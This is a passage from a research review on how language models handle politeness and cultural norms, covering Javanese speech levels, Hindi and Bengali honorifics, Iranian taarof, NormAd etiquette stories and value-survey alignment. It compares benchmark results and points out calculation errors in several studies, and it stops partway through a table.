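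GPT-4o also never answered "ngoko alus". It labelled 44 per cent of those sentences krama alus, 31 per cent ngoko and 24 per cent krama. The confusion with krama alus is understandable, since the two levels share their respectful words and differ only in the ordinary vocabulary around them. A model would make this mistake if it classified a sentence by one conspicuous honorific and disregarded the other words.

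This is mostly a failure of knowledge, because the task doesn't require the model to judge who should say what to whom. Part of the failure may come from not knowing the labels, since a model could understand a sentence and still not know what "ngoko alus" means. The team tried only one prompt, so we don't know how much four short definitions would have improved the results.

### How well they write each level

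To test production, the team asked models to rewrite a sentence from one named level to another, again without examples. They scored the rewrites from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with a reference version. Neighbouring levels share many words, so a model that returned the sentence unchanged would earn some points. The table compares two models with this "copying" baseline for seven of the twelve pairs of levels.

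| From | To | Copying | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ngoko | ngoko alus | 30.3 | 23.7 | 2.5 |
| ngoko | krama | 10.1 | 22.9 | 11.8 |
| ngoko | krama alus | 8.2 | 19.7 | 4.4 |
| krama | krama alus | 31.5 | 32.6 | 0.8 |
| krama | ngoko | 10.0 | 36.8 | 27.4 |
| krama alus | ngoko | 8.2 | 29.9 | 21.7 |
| krama alus | krama | 31.4 | 25.6 | 9.4 |

In nine of the twelve pairs, GPT-4o scored higher than copying the input unchanged would have. It translated out of krama much better than into it, scoring 36.8 points from krama to ngoko and 22.9 from ngoko to krama. It did worse than copying when asked to raise ngoko to ngoko alus, even though that may take only two or three changed words.

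Gemini's lowest scores are so far below the score for copying the input that the model may often have returned something other than a plain rewritten sentence. None of the five open models exceeded 1.3 points on any pair, and some answered in Indonesian.

GPT-4o partly succeeded in changing a remark about someone's hair from ngoko to krama alus. The ngoko original, *Rambutmu ambune kok wangi, nganggo sampo apa?*, means roughly "Your hair smells nice, what shampoo do you use?" The model wrote *Rambut panjenengan ambune kok wangi, nganggo sampo punapa?* It replaced "your" and "what" with polite words but left "hair", "smell" and "use" in ngoko, where the reference has *rikma*, *gandanipun* and *ngagem*. The model failed in producing the polite form, since the prompt had named the level and the model had evidently understood that it should be more polite.

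The translation results were similar. When translating from Indonesian into Javanese, GPT-4o scored 27.8 for ngoko but only 14 to 16 for each of the other three levels. The gap was smaller from Javanese into Indonesian, where it scored 38.3 for ngoko and 33.3 for krama. GPT-4o therefore seems to understand krama nearly as well as ngoko but to write it much less well. A model with this weakness would fail many of the 160 conversations even if it judged every relationship correctly.

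Aji and Cohn tested understanding more thoroughly with *LORAXBENCH*, using models as recent as Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3. They compared formal and casual versions of the same material in Javanese (krama and ngoko), Sundanese (lemes and loma) and Madurese (engghi ethen and enja'iya). The tasks included answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another and translating into Indonesian. All models did better with casual than with formal Javanese on every task. In Sundanese and Madurese, neither register had a consistent advantage.

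The size of the difference between registers can't explain this. Formal and casual Madurese sentences share slightly fewer words than the Javanese ones (a similarity of 0.10, against 0.11), yet formal Madurese was not consistently harder. Aji and Cohn suspect that how often people write each register matters more. Developers therefore can't assume that models will do worse in the polite register of every language with speech levels.

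Poor prompt wording probably doesn't explain the Javanese gap. The researchers tried a plain prompt, one that pointed out the similarity to Indonesian and, for languages with a suitable dictionary, one that supplied translations of individual words. The gap remained even though they reported the best result for each setting. But the tasks test only whether a model understands a register, not whether it can choose krama for a grandmother or write a sentence in it.

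### Who receives respect in Hindi and Bengali

A model's judgement is easier to assess in Hindi and Bengali, where the models below produced many respectful and many plain forms, than in Javanese, where gaps in knowledge and production obscure it. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) examines how models refer to a third person. A Hindi writer who says "she is a doctor" must choose between the respectful *ve chikitsak hain* and the plain *vah chikitsak hai*. Bengali has a similar choice between *tini* and *se*, with matching verb forms. The relevant relationship is between the writer and the person described, and the reader's rank doesn't affect the choice.

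For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o label the opening paragraphs of 10,731 Hindi and 10,554 Bengali Wikipedia articles about individual people, gods, animals and fictional characters. Respectful forms appeared in 77.9 per cent of the Hindi articles and 86.6 per cent of the Bengali ones. Writers in both languages tended not to use them for infamous people, the young or foreigners. Articles in both languages use plain forms for Lord Lytton, a British colonial figure.

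Women received respectful forms less often than men, especially in Hindi. Calculated from the published ratios, the shares were about 68 per cent for women and 82 per cent for men in Hindi, and 85 and 88 per cent in Bengali. Malala Yousafzai, for instance, receives respectful forms in the Bengali article but not in the Hindi one.

The researchers then gave six models a description of a person and asked for a vivid paragraph in Hindi or Bengali. The description gave attributes such as gender, age, fame, era and whether the person belonged to the language's own culture. One version of the prompt supplied a name, while the other asked for a completely fictional character with a made-up name. In the translation tasks, the model first wrote its paragraph in English, which has no such forms, and then translated it. GPT-4o labelled the results. The table gives the percentage that used respectful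 forms.

| Model | Hindi, written, named | Hindi, written, invented | Hindi, translated, named | Hindi, translated, invented | Bengali, written, named | Bengali, written, invented | Bengali, translated, named | Bengali, translated, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 81 | 56 | 61 | 85 | 89 | 49 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80 | 95 | 38 | 57 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 68 |
| Gemma 7B | 73 | 59 | 50 | 74 | 27 | 15 | 47 | 87 |
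| Mistral 7B | 18 | 24 | 29 | 68 | 76 | 70 | 35 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93 | 96 | 64 | 84 | 99 | 98 | 63 | 79 |
| Krutrim-2 | 71 | 87 | 35 | 75 | 97 | 99 | 53 | 83 |

The same model could behave very differently across tasks. Krutrim-2, an Indian model, used respectful forms for 71 per cent of named people when writing in Hindi and for 35 per cent when translating into it. When the prompt included a name, respectful forms were less common in translation than in writing for ten of the twelve model-language combinations.

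English may be part of the reason, because Hindi writers show respect by using plural forms for one person, and a word-for-word translation of "she is" or "he was" produces the plain form. The prompt for free writing, by contrast, calls for a discussion of the person's legacy and impact on society, even if the person is infamous. That encourages the tone of a tribute, in which respectful forms are natural.

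Mukherjee and colleagues nevertheless describe free writing as the task that weakened the norms, meaning that GPT-4o distinguished less between kinds of people, above all when it had to invent the person. Its translations with a name matched Wikipedia's pattern more closely, plausibly because a translator can read about someone's deeds and reputation before choosing the first pronoun, while a model writing freely settles on a form within a sentence or two and then has to stay consistent. The model may also associate a real name with the forms other writers have used for that person.

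The researchers' figures only partly support this account. Their statistical model gives each attribute a coefficient, which is positive if the attribute makes respectful forms more likely and negative if less likely. The table compares Wikipedia with GPT-4o's free writing about invented people.

| Attribute | Hindi Wikipedia | Hindi, GPT-4o | Bengali Wikipedia | Bengali, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
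| Famous | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Infamous | −0.81 | −1.41 | −0.65 | −1.24 |
| Over 60 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Under 18 | −0.84 | −1.06 | −0.61 | −1.12 |
| Male | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.42 | −0.25 |
| Female | −0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Native to the culture | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Foreign | −0.39 | −0.56 | −0.17 | −0.03 |

GPT-4o distinguished the famous from the infamous, and the old from the young, at least as sharply as Wikipedia's writers did. The large gap between men and women in Hindi shrank to almost nothing, and in Bengali the gender gap slightly reversed. The gap between natives and foreigners nearly vanished in Bengali but grew in Hindi. GPT-4o therefore kept some of Wikipedia's patterns and dropped others, so "weakened" is a poor description of the change.

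Not every departure from Wikipedia's usage is a mistake. Few people would fault a model for showing women as much respect as men. Native speakers who were asked which forms they would use in 100 such articles chose respectful ones for 81 per cent of the Hindi entries and 91 per cent of the Bengali ones, more often than Wikipedia does, though they didn't always agree with each other. The extreme rates in the table are harder to defend. Llama 3.1 used respectful forms for practically every Bengali character it wrote about, including villains, so it seems to use them by default, whoever the character is.

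The results for infamous people and for people under 18 need caution because the samples were small. Only 83 Hindi and 130 Bengali articles were about infamous people, and about 65 in each language were about someone under 18. In a check against human labels, GPT-4o missed about 15 per cent of the respectful Bengali texts, so the true Bengali rates are probably higher. The paper gives the number of people in the model tests as 1,000 in one place and 10,000 per language in another. It also swaps the two Wikipedia figures when comparing them with the models, which makes the models' Hindi look less respectful than it is. With the correct figure, GPT-4o's 81 per cent for invented people is slightly above Wikipedia's rate.

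The larger models, at least, could clearly produce both forms, so the study shows a difference in how they chose between them. It doesn't show that prompting failed, because although the four tasks varied what the models had to do, no prompt asked for respectful forms or explained when to use them. One sentence of such instruction might have removed much of the variation.

*BanglaSocialBench* (2026) tests how models address a listener in Bengali. The model has to infer whether to use *apni*, *tumi* or *tui* from cues such as a difference in age, a social role or the purpose of the conversation. All the prompts are in Bengali, which removes one weakness of the Javanese conversation test, where models had to apply Javanese manners to a situation described in English.

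### Reading the relationship itself

The Javanese scenarios state who ranks higher, and the Hindi and Bengali prompts list the person's attributes. People rarely state such things in ordinary conversation. A Korean employee doesn't say that a colleague is two years older and a close friend, yet both facts affect the verb endings. A model that infers these facts incorrectly will choose the wrong form even if it has learned every rule.

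*Too Polite to be Human* (2025) tested this ability in Korean with a discourse completion task, a linguistics method in which people respond to a described situation. The researchers varied the speakers' relative rank, their intimacy and the emotional tone. They asked the models to interpret the situation instead of replying, and compared their answers with those of Korean speakers. Most models struggled when the cues to the relationship were ambiguous, and they tended to show more empathy than the Korean speakers.

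Larger models were not significantly better, nor were models fine-tuned on Korean. This is a failure of judgement, because the models didn't have to produce any honorific forms. The fine-tuning result also suggests that more Korean text would not be enough to fix it. But the study is about empathy, so a model that misjudged the mood of a conversation might still have picked the right verb ending. Its main comparison is between models and people, so it doesn't show how much a fuller description of the relationship would help.

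For Japanese, Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, introduced a test called J-PragEval, whose first version has 56 items for each of four sub-tasks:

- Honorific register, such as how a junior employee should address a client's senior manager.
- Implicit subjects, where the model must work out who did something in a dialogue that leaves the subject unsaid.
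- In-group and out-group reference, such as the choice between *ageru* and *kureru*, which both mean "give" but reflect whose side the speaker takes.
- Indirect refusal, such as trailing off after *chotto* ("a little…") instead of saying no.

Each item has two scenarios, meant to differ only in the social point at issue, and two ready-made continuations. The model doesn't write anything. A program computes which continuation has the higher probability under the model in each scenario, adjusting for length. Braun ran the test on one model, TinySwallow-1.5B, which is tiny by current standards at 1.5 billion parameters.

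| Sub-task | Right in the first scenario | Right in the second scenario | Preference changed with the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honorific register | 55% | 34% | 93% |
| Implicit subject | 61% | 46% | 77% |
| In-group and out-group | 82% | 77% | 79% |
| Indirect refusal | 0% | 2% | 43% |

Braun treats the 93 per cent as a clear success for honorifics, but a preference can change in the wrong direction. The model was right in only 34 per cent of the second scenarios, so it was right in both scenarios for at most 19 of the 56 items.

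The honorific figures are also inconsistent. The model gave 31 right answers in the first scenario and 19 in the second, so at least 12 items must have had exactly one right answer, which means that the model preferred the same continuation both times. But if its preference changed for 93 per cent of items, there can be only four such items. The refusal figures are inconsistent too, because if the model was wrong in both scenarios for nearly every item, its preference must have changed nearly every time, not 43 per cent of the time.

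Braun attributes the refusal results to the test material. The indirect answers are much longer than the direct ones, and the paired scenarios differ in more than the social point being tested. Braun also wrote the items alone, following a style guide, and plans a second batch with independent annotation by native speakers. With 56 items per sub-task, even valid percentages would have a margin of error of 10 to 13 points.

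The test doesn't require the model to produce the right form itself, so any real failure must be one of knowledge or judgement. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations could tell the two honorific scenarios apart with 96 per cent accuracy. This hints that the failure was one of judgement, because the activations contained some information about the difference even though the model's choices were often wrong. Braun gave each scenario in only one wording, so the results can't show whether a clearer prompt would have led the model to use that information.

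## Role-play tests of ritual politeness and stated norms

A model can choose the right Korean verb ending and still accept something it should have declined. Many social norms concern such choices, including whether to take the better chair, how to answer a compliment or who pays for lunch. These norms test judgement more cleanly than honorifics do, because the right reply usually needs only ordinary words that any current model can write, such as "No, please, let me pay."

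### An offer to decline

Taarof is the Iranian system of ritual politeness, in which people make offers they may not mean, decline things they want, and insist when the other person declines. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a taxi driver who says at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." An Iranian passenger takes this as a courtesy and insists on paying. Someone who answers "That's very kind, thank you so much!" is polite by most standards but leaves the driver unpaid.

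Language models tend to accept such offers with thanks. When a co-worker in one scenario offers to share lunch, Llama 3 replies, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some."

Whether to decline an offer depends on who is offering what to whom, and on how many times they have already offered it. An employee whose boss offers coffee should refuse at first, but a chief executive should accept when an employee brings everyone a traditional tea, because refusing could seem disrespectful. A guest who has turned down chocolate a couple of times and then hears "I won't take no for an answer" should take a piece.

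### How models and people did on TaarofBench

Sadr and colleagues built *TaarofBench*, a test of the custom of taarof with 450 role-play scenarios on 12 topics, including gifts, payment, invitations, compliments and requests. They collected 30 types of taarof from academic and cultural sources, wrote 150 scenarios by hand and had GPT-4 produce two variations of each. Five native speakers reviewed the whole set. About 70 per cent of the scenarios call for taarof and the rest for a direct reply.

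The standard prompt is in English. It places the scene "in Iran", gives both roles, quotes what the other person says and asks the model for the next turn. It doesn't mention taarof or state any rule, so it is a minimal form of cultural prompting. GPT-4 judged whether each reply matched the behaviour the researchers had specified for that scenario. Its verdicts agreed with human labels on 94 per cent of a sample of 50 replies.

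The five models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 further trained on Persian text. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios. Eleven were native Persian speakers, eleven were heritage speakers, who know the language through their families but typically grew up abroad, and eleven were non-Iranians.

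| Who replied | Correct where taarof is right (%) | Correct where a direct reply is right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models (range) | 34–42 | 76–93 |

The models did about as well as people from outside the culture. The models' high scores on scenarios that call for a direct reply are weak evidence of understanding, since a model with no knowledge of Iran would get most of them right by accepting every offer with thanks. Even native speakers departed from the written expectation in almost one taarof scenario out of five, so the expectation describes the most common reply, not the only acceptable one.

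The paper also gives overall scores of 52.0 to 56.2 per cent, which are hard to use. DeepSeek got 36.6 per cent of the taarof scenarios right, so to score 56.2 per cent overall it would have needed to get almost every direct scenario right, and no model got more than 93 per cent of those.

All five models did best with gifts and worst when they had to make a request or respond to a compliment. Sadr and colleagues point out that refusing a gift at first is also customary in Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette, so the models' training data probably contains more examples of it. Real taarof can take several rounds, but every scenario ends after one reply, so the test can't show whether a model would stop declining at the right time.

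*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that *TaarofBench* covers too particular a type of interaction to assess cultural alignment in general. That is fair, but the narrow scope is useful for testing whether prompt instructions work, because a model's mistakes are easier to identify when the test covers one well-described custom.

### Prompting in Persian and naming Iran

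The researchers reran the taarof scenarios with two changes to the prompt. The table gives the effect of each change in percentage points, compared with the English prompt that mentions Iran.

| Model | "In Iran" removed | Scenario translated into Persian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | little change | +33.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | little change | +32.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | little change | +25.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −11.7 | +12.8 |
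| Dorna | −4.5 | +11.0 |

Translating the prompts into Persian raised DeepSeek's score from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, above that of the heritage speakers. The larger models must therefore have contained a good deal of information about taarof that they failed to apply in English, even when the prompt named Iran. The Persian versions also name Iran, so their gain is in addition to any effect of naming the country.

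One possible reason is that the same offer reads differently in the two languages. "Be my guest" is a sincere invitation in most English text, while Persian drivers and shopkeepers refuse payment with stock phrases, and Persian training text will often show the customer insisting on paying. If so, the Persian translation gave the models a clearer sign that the offer was a ritual, as well as a cue to the culture. Training on more Persian text was not enough by itself, since Dorna scored 40.7 per cent in English and the original Llama 3 scored 41.7.

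A third change was to the user's gender. In 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in this respect, GPT-4o met the expectation 43.6 per cent of the time with women and 30.9 per cent with men, and Claude did so 46.4 and 32.7 per cent of the time. Iranians may also use more taarof with women, but the models often justified their replies with stereotypes. GPT-4o declined a woman's offer of lunch, saying that sharing food would be inappropriate "given our genders", which has nothing to do with taarof. A judge that checks only whether the model declined would pass this reply, so the models' scores probably include some replies that met the expectation for reasons unrelated to taarof.

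### Polite replies that break the custom

Sadr and colleagues also ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an Intel program that classifies text by politeness. It rated 84.5 per cent of them polite or somewhat polite, yet only 41.7 per cent did what taarof requires. In the failures, Llama typically accepted an offer at once, agreed with a compliment or asked directly for a favour. Playing a student whose handwriting a classmate admires, for instance, it thanked the classmate and mentioned practising a lot.

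An instruction to be polite is unlikely to fix this. Llama's responses were already polite in the usual English sense, and the instruction might only make a model thank the taxi driver more warmly. A useful instruction would have to name the action, for example "decline a first offer of food or payment", and cover exceptions such as the employee's tea.

The researchers tested neither kind of instruction, and none of their prompts mentioned taarof by name. Their results therefore show how little the models inferred from the words "in Iran", but not how well the models would follow a written rule.

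*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested vaguer hints in English group chats. It gave eight models 38 conversations in which the other members follow an unstated local rule, such as answering bad news with a practical suggestion and no sympathy. Asking the models to fit in with the group's tone and habits had no effect on average (32.2 per cent correct, against 33.2 without the request). Telling them that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant raised the average to 46.1 per cent.

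The hint's effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 47 points to reach 84.2 per cent and Claude Fable 5 gained 34 to reach 81.6, while GPT-5.5 barely changed and Mistral Medium 3.1 lost 10.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all the replies, including its own. A similar hint might help less with taarof, because a taxi driver's single remark doesn't contain examples of the rule for the model to find, as these chats did.

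Models from 2026 still misread rituals of this kind in other languages. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) contains 578 test items written by native speakers of Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one, a young relative at a Malayalam wedding accepts a cash gift while saying that it wasn't necessary, and models predicted a genuine refusal. The models also took the Hindi *dekhte hain, try karungi* ("let's see, I'll try") to mean that the speaker would come, whereas native speakers hear a polite no. The five models tested included Gemma 4 31B and Sarvam-105B, which its developer trained specially on Indian languages. Each prompt contained three examples, which served to fix the answer format and were the same for every kind of item.

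### Training Llama 3 to use taarof

Sadr and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the custom in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a good reply to each training scenario. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training example pairs a good reply with a bad one, and training adjusts the weights to make the good reply more probable, relative to the bad one, than it was in the original model.

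The training data consisted of 532 labelled examples, drawn from the five tested models' replies and additional replies from GPT-4. The researchers held back 105 scenarios for testing and kept all variations of a scenario together in either the training set or the test set.

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 21.8 per cent from supervised fine-tuning and 42.3 per cent from DPO. Both figures are percentage points and cover only the test scenarios that call for taarof. The published percentages imply that there were 78 such scenarios and 27 that call for a direct reply.

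| Llama 3 8B | Taarof scenarios correct (of 78) | Direct scenarios correct (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 29 (37.2%) | 17 (63.0%) |
| Twelve exemplars in the prompt | 45 (57.6%) | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46 (59.0%) | 21 (77.8%) |
| DPO | 62 (79.5%) | 19 (70.4%) |

With twelve examples, one for each topic, the model scored within one scenario of supervised fine-tuning. Only DPO clearly beat the examples, although the paper describes them as lagging behind both training methods. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on the training scenarios to 93.5 per cent, so the model evidently learned many replies without learning the custom behind them. The results for direct scenarios show that neither trained model improved on taarof simply by refusing everything.

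The DPO-trained model's 79.5 per cent is close to the native speakers' 81.8, but the comparison overstates the model's performance. The native speakers answered a different selection of scenarios, and GPT-4 both wrote part of the training data and judged the results. GPT-4's judging could also be lenient. In one scenario at a cinema, the DPO-trained model insisted on buying the popcorn because the other person was "a guest in our home", and GPT-4 accepted the reply.

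### One story with three amounts of context

*TaarofBench* never states the rule to the model. An earlier test does, and it also shows how much less a country's name is worth. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, had GPT-4 write about 2,600 short stories on etiquette in 75 countries, based on the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource. The model reads a story and judges whether a character's behaviour is acceptable, answering yes, no or neither. In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The prompt adds one of three kinds of context:

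- The country alone, here Egypt.
- The country and a general value, here appreciation of the host's effort.
- The rule itself, which is to leave a little food on the plate.

The right answer is no, and only the third prompt makes that plain to someone who doesn't know Egyptian manners.

*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models and a corrected set of 2,615 stories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both studies.

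| | Country | Country and value | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models in 2024 | 51–56 | 59–63 | 82–88 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.9 | 62.6 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.3 | 71.5 | 92.8 |
| People | – | 91.6 | 95.6 |

GPT-4's 87.6 per cent is the top of the 2024 range for the rule. The *NormAd* abstract puts the best result below 82 per cent, apparently excluding GPT-4 because it had written the stories. The human figure for country and value is less reliable than it looks, because it is based on 36 stories from India, China and South Korea.

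With the rule in the prompt, the older models still struggled most with stories where the correct answer was "neither". The five best averaged 42 per cent on these stories, while people got 98 per cent. Rao and colleagues suspected that the models were overconfident and tended to agree. Norms about gifts were also difficult even when the prompt stated them, perhaps because they can specify details such as number and colour.

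The 2026 audit found another problem with the "neither" stories, each of which is paired with an irrelevant rule. In one, a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving, while the rule is about dressing neatly. A careful reader who sees the rule can tell that it is irrelevant, but a reader who sees only a country's name cannot know which rule the story is supposed to be irrelevant to. The results for each type of story show this effect.

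| Model | Context | Acceptable behaviour (% right) | Violations (% right) | "Neither" (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Rule | 96.3 | 96.9 | 84.1 |
| | Country and value | 96.9 | 96.0 | 14.7 |
| | Country | 96.2 | 91.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Rule | 98.3 | 96.2 | 71.8 |
| | Country and value | 96.5 | 73.9 | 10.2 |
| | Country | 96.5 | 62.3 | 1.0 |

Since "neither" is the correct answer for 30.5 per cent of the stories, a model that knew every custom but never gave that answer would score 69.5 per cent. Gemini's score of 65.3 per cent is close to that limit. When the "neither" stories are excluded, naming the country worked nearly as well for Gemini as stating the rule. Its accuracy was about 97 per cent with the rule and 94 per cent with the country alone.

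GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 97 to 80 per cent on the same basis, and it accepted more than a third of violations when given only the country's name. If a developer relied on cultural prompting, Luna would therefore seldom object to correct behaviour but would miss many violations.

Models still make mistakes when the prompt states the rule, partly because the question never explains what "neither" means. Adding a definition raised average accuracy on "neither" stories across seven models from 47 to 80 per cent, while a sentence that allowed the answer without defining it raised it to 66 per cent. But the definition also lowered accuracy on the other stories by 13 points, because the models began to answer "neither" too often.

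Both studies used English throughout. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did no better when prompted in a culture's own language, but *TaarofBench* contradicts this for at least one custom. Rao and colleagues also found that the best models did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from African and Islamic countries.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), a later study, complicates that last finding. GPT-5 and three other models estimated the norms of more developed societies more accurately, but most of the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how unusual each society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between situations.

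### Stated norms that contradict the model's default

Language models follow a stated norm more readily when it matches the answer they would have given anyway. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested this in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, using norms from 75 countries. When the prompt named the country, the models adopted true norms that matched their defaults in 98 to 99 per cent of cases, and true norms that contradicted their defaults in about 85 per cent. Leaving out the country's name lowered the 85 per cent figure by about 20 points or more for Llama and Gemma, even though the prompt still stated the norm.

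The name also made these two models more likely to adopt false norms. Llama adopted norms that contradicted the country's custom in 74 per cent of cases, Gemma in 77 per cent and Qwen in only 49 per cent. If a developer writes a mistaken custom into the prompt, the model will often follow it.

Judging a story is also easier than working a norm into a useful answer. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder task with questions that have an unstated cultural side, such as a request for sunscreen advice from someone going where people expect modest clothing. One model wrote out the relevant norms, and a second, the small Qwen3.5-4B, answered with those norms in its prompt. On the 483-question SafeWorld set, the share of answers that reflected at least one correct norm rose from 52 per cent to 73 per cent when an untrained 9-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the norms,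 and to 84 per cent when Claude Opus 5.5 did.

On CultureBank, a second set of questions, norms written by the smaller Qwen model lowered the share from 81 per cent to 68. The scoring there gave no credit when the norm writer failed to produce usable output, which may explain some of the drop. Irrelevant or mistaken norms could explain the rest, since the answering model had to work with whatever it received.

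## Value surveys of models told which culture to represent

Cultural prompting works best on questionnaires about values. Researchers give a language model questions from a survey that people in many countries have already answered, and compare its answers with each country's. They then ask again, telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country. The prompt has worked if the model's answers move closer to those of people who live there.

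### Measuring the distance to a country

The present form of the approach dates from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), which compared five OpenAI models with survey data from 107 countries and territories. *PNAS Nexus* published it in 2024. An earlier team had told GPT-3 to answer for five countries and found that it still misrepresented their values.

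Tao and colleagues used ten questions from the Integrated Values Surveys, a merger of two long-running international surveys. The questions cover subjects such as happiness, trust in others, respect for authority, abortion and the importance of God. A statistical procedure reduces the ten answers to two coordinates on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and environmental protection. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values.

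The distance is the length of a straight line between the model's point and the country's:

d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

Suppose a model is at (3, 1) and a country at (0, −3). The differences are 3 and 4, so the distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. If naming the country moves the model to (1, −3), the distance falls to 1.

With no country in the prompt, all five models gave answers resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told each model that it was "an average human being born in" the named country and living there. GPT-4o's average distance from the countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its answers moved closer to those of 71 per cent of them. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo moved closer to 78 and 81 per cent of the countries, respectively.

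Results varied widely between countries. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while its distance from Finland grew from 0.20 to 2.43. The model's default answers already closely matched Finland's, which left almost no room for improvement. But its distance from Taiwan also grew, from 2.40 to 3.94, so a close starting point can't explain every failure.

A model's position on the map also depends on wording unrelated to culture. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) changed only the tone of the prompt, from neutral to friendly or combative, and named no country. This moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, nearly three times GPT-4o's average gain when the prompt named a country, but barely moved Qwen2.5 3B. Random shifts would not bring a model closer to more than 70 per cent of countries, so the average benefit of cultural prompting is probably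 real, but a figure for one model and one country is much less reliable.

### Eight models and six countries

Two studies from the University of Virginia, both from December 2025, use a different questionnaire. Its 24 questions, by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, are mostly about work and private life, and the answers yield six scores. One of them, power distance, depends partly on how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. The distance here is the sum of the six differences, ignoring whether each is positive or negative:

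D = |m₁ − c₁| + |m₂ − c₂| + … + |m₆ − c₆|

In this formula, m is the model's scores and c is the country's. The table applies the formula to GPT-4o and China, using model scores from the English prompts in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025).

| Dimension | People in China | GPT-4o, no country | Difference | GPT-4o, "from China" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 80 | 36.75 | 43.25 | 82.75 | 2.75 |
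| Individualism | 20 | 60.5 | 40.5 | 43 | 23 |
| Masculinity | 66 | 43 | 23 | 60.5 | 5.5 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 30 | 40 | 10 | 39.5 | 9.5 |
| Long-term orientation | 87 | 43 | 44 | 42.75 | 44.25 |
| Indulgence | 24 | 78.75 | 54.75 | 53.75 | 29.75 |
| **Distance** | | | **215.5** | | **114.75** |

Naming China nearly halved the distance. Power distance moved almost exactly to the Chinese score, but long-term orientation did not move at all.

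*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025), the broader of the two studies, tested DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Each model completed the survey 50 times per country. When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. When it named one, the total distance across six countries fell for seven models but rose from 699 to 962 for Llama.

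The percentages in the paper's table of models overstate the gains because they divide each change by the distance after prompting instead of the distance before. DeepSeek V3.1's improvement of 30.87 per cent is 23.6 per cent by the usual calculation. The figures for countries don't have this problem. Their table adds up the distances of all eight models, and its last column counts the models that moved closer.

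| Country named | Distance without the name | Distance with it | Change | Models that moved closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,276 | 991 | −22.3% | 6 of 8 |
| Japan | 1,675 | 1,355 | −19.1% | 7 of 8 |
| China | 1,677 | 1,388 | −17.2% | 6 of 8 |
| United States | 1,028 | 892 | −13.2% | 6 of 8 |
| Iran | 1,129 | 1,169 | +3.5% | 3 of 8 |
| France | 1,310 | 1,489 | +13.6% | 3 of 8 |

Across all six countries, the distance fell by 10 per cent. For Iran it rose slightly, by 3.54 per cent, but this was the net result of large changes in both directions. Mistral's distance halved, while the total for the other seven models grew by 15 per cent.

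France is the more surprising failure, since the models were presumably trained on a great deal of French text. Every model that Luther and Brown told to be French scored closer to the United States than to France. The models seem to have given France a generic Western profile. France scores 68 for power distance and 86 for uncertainty avoidance, while the models' French personas averaged about 27 and 49.

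The exact figures depend on the constant that Hofstede's formulas include for each dimension. Luther and Brown set these constants so that the models' results centred on 50. The two studies therefore use different constants, which differ by 12.5 points for long-term orientation. DeepSeek V3, when prompted in English with no country specified, is 98 points from the United States in one study and 69 in the other. A change as small as Iran's might not appear with different constants.

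### Prompts in English and in Chinese

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* covers only the United States and China but repeats every test in Simplified Chinese. Across six models, cultural prompts reduced the total distance by 18.7 per cent in English and 4.9 per cent in Chinese, though each figure combines two very different results.

| Language of the prompt | Country named | Distance without the name | Distance with it | Change | Models that moved closer |
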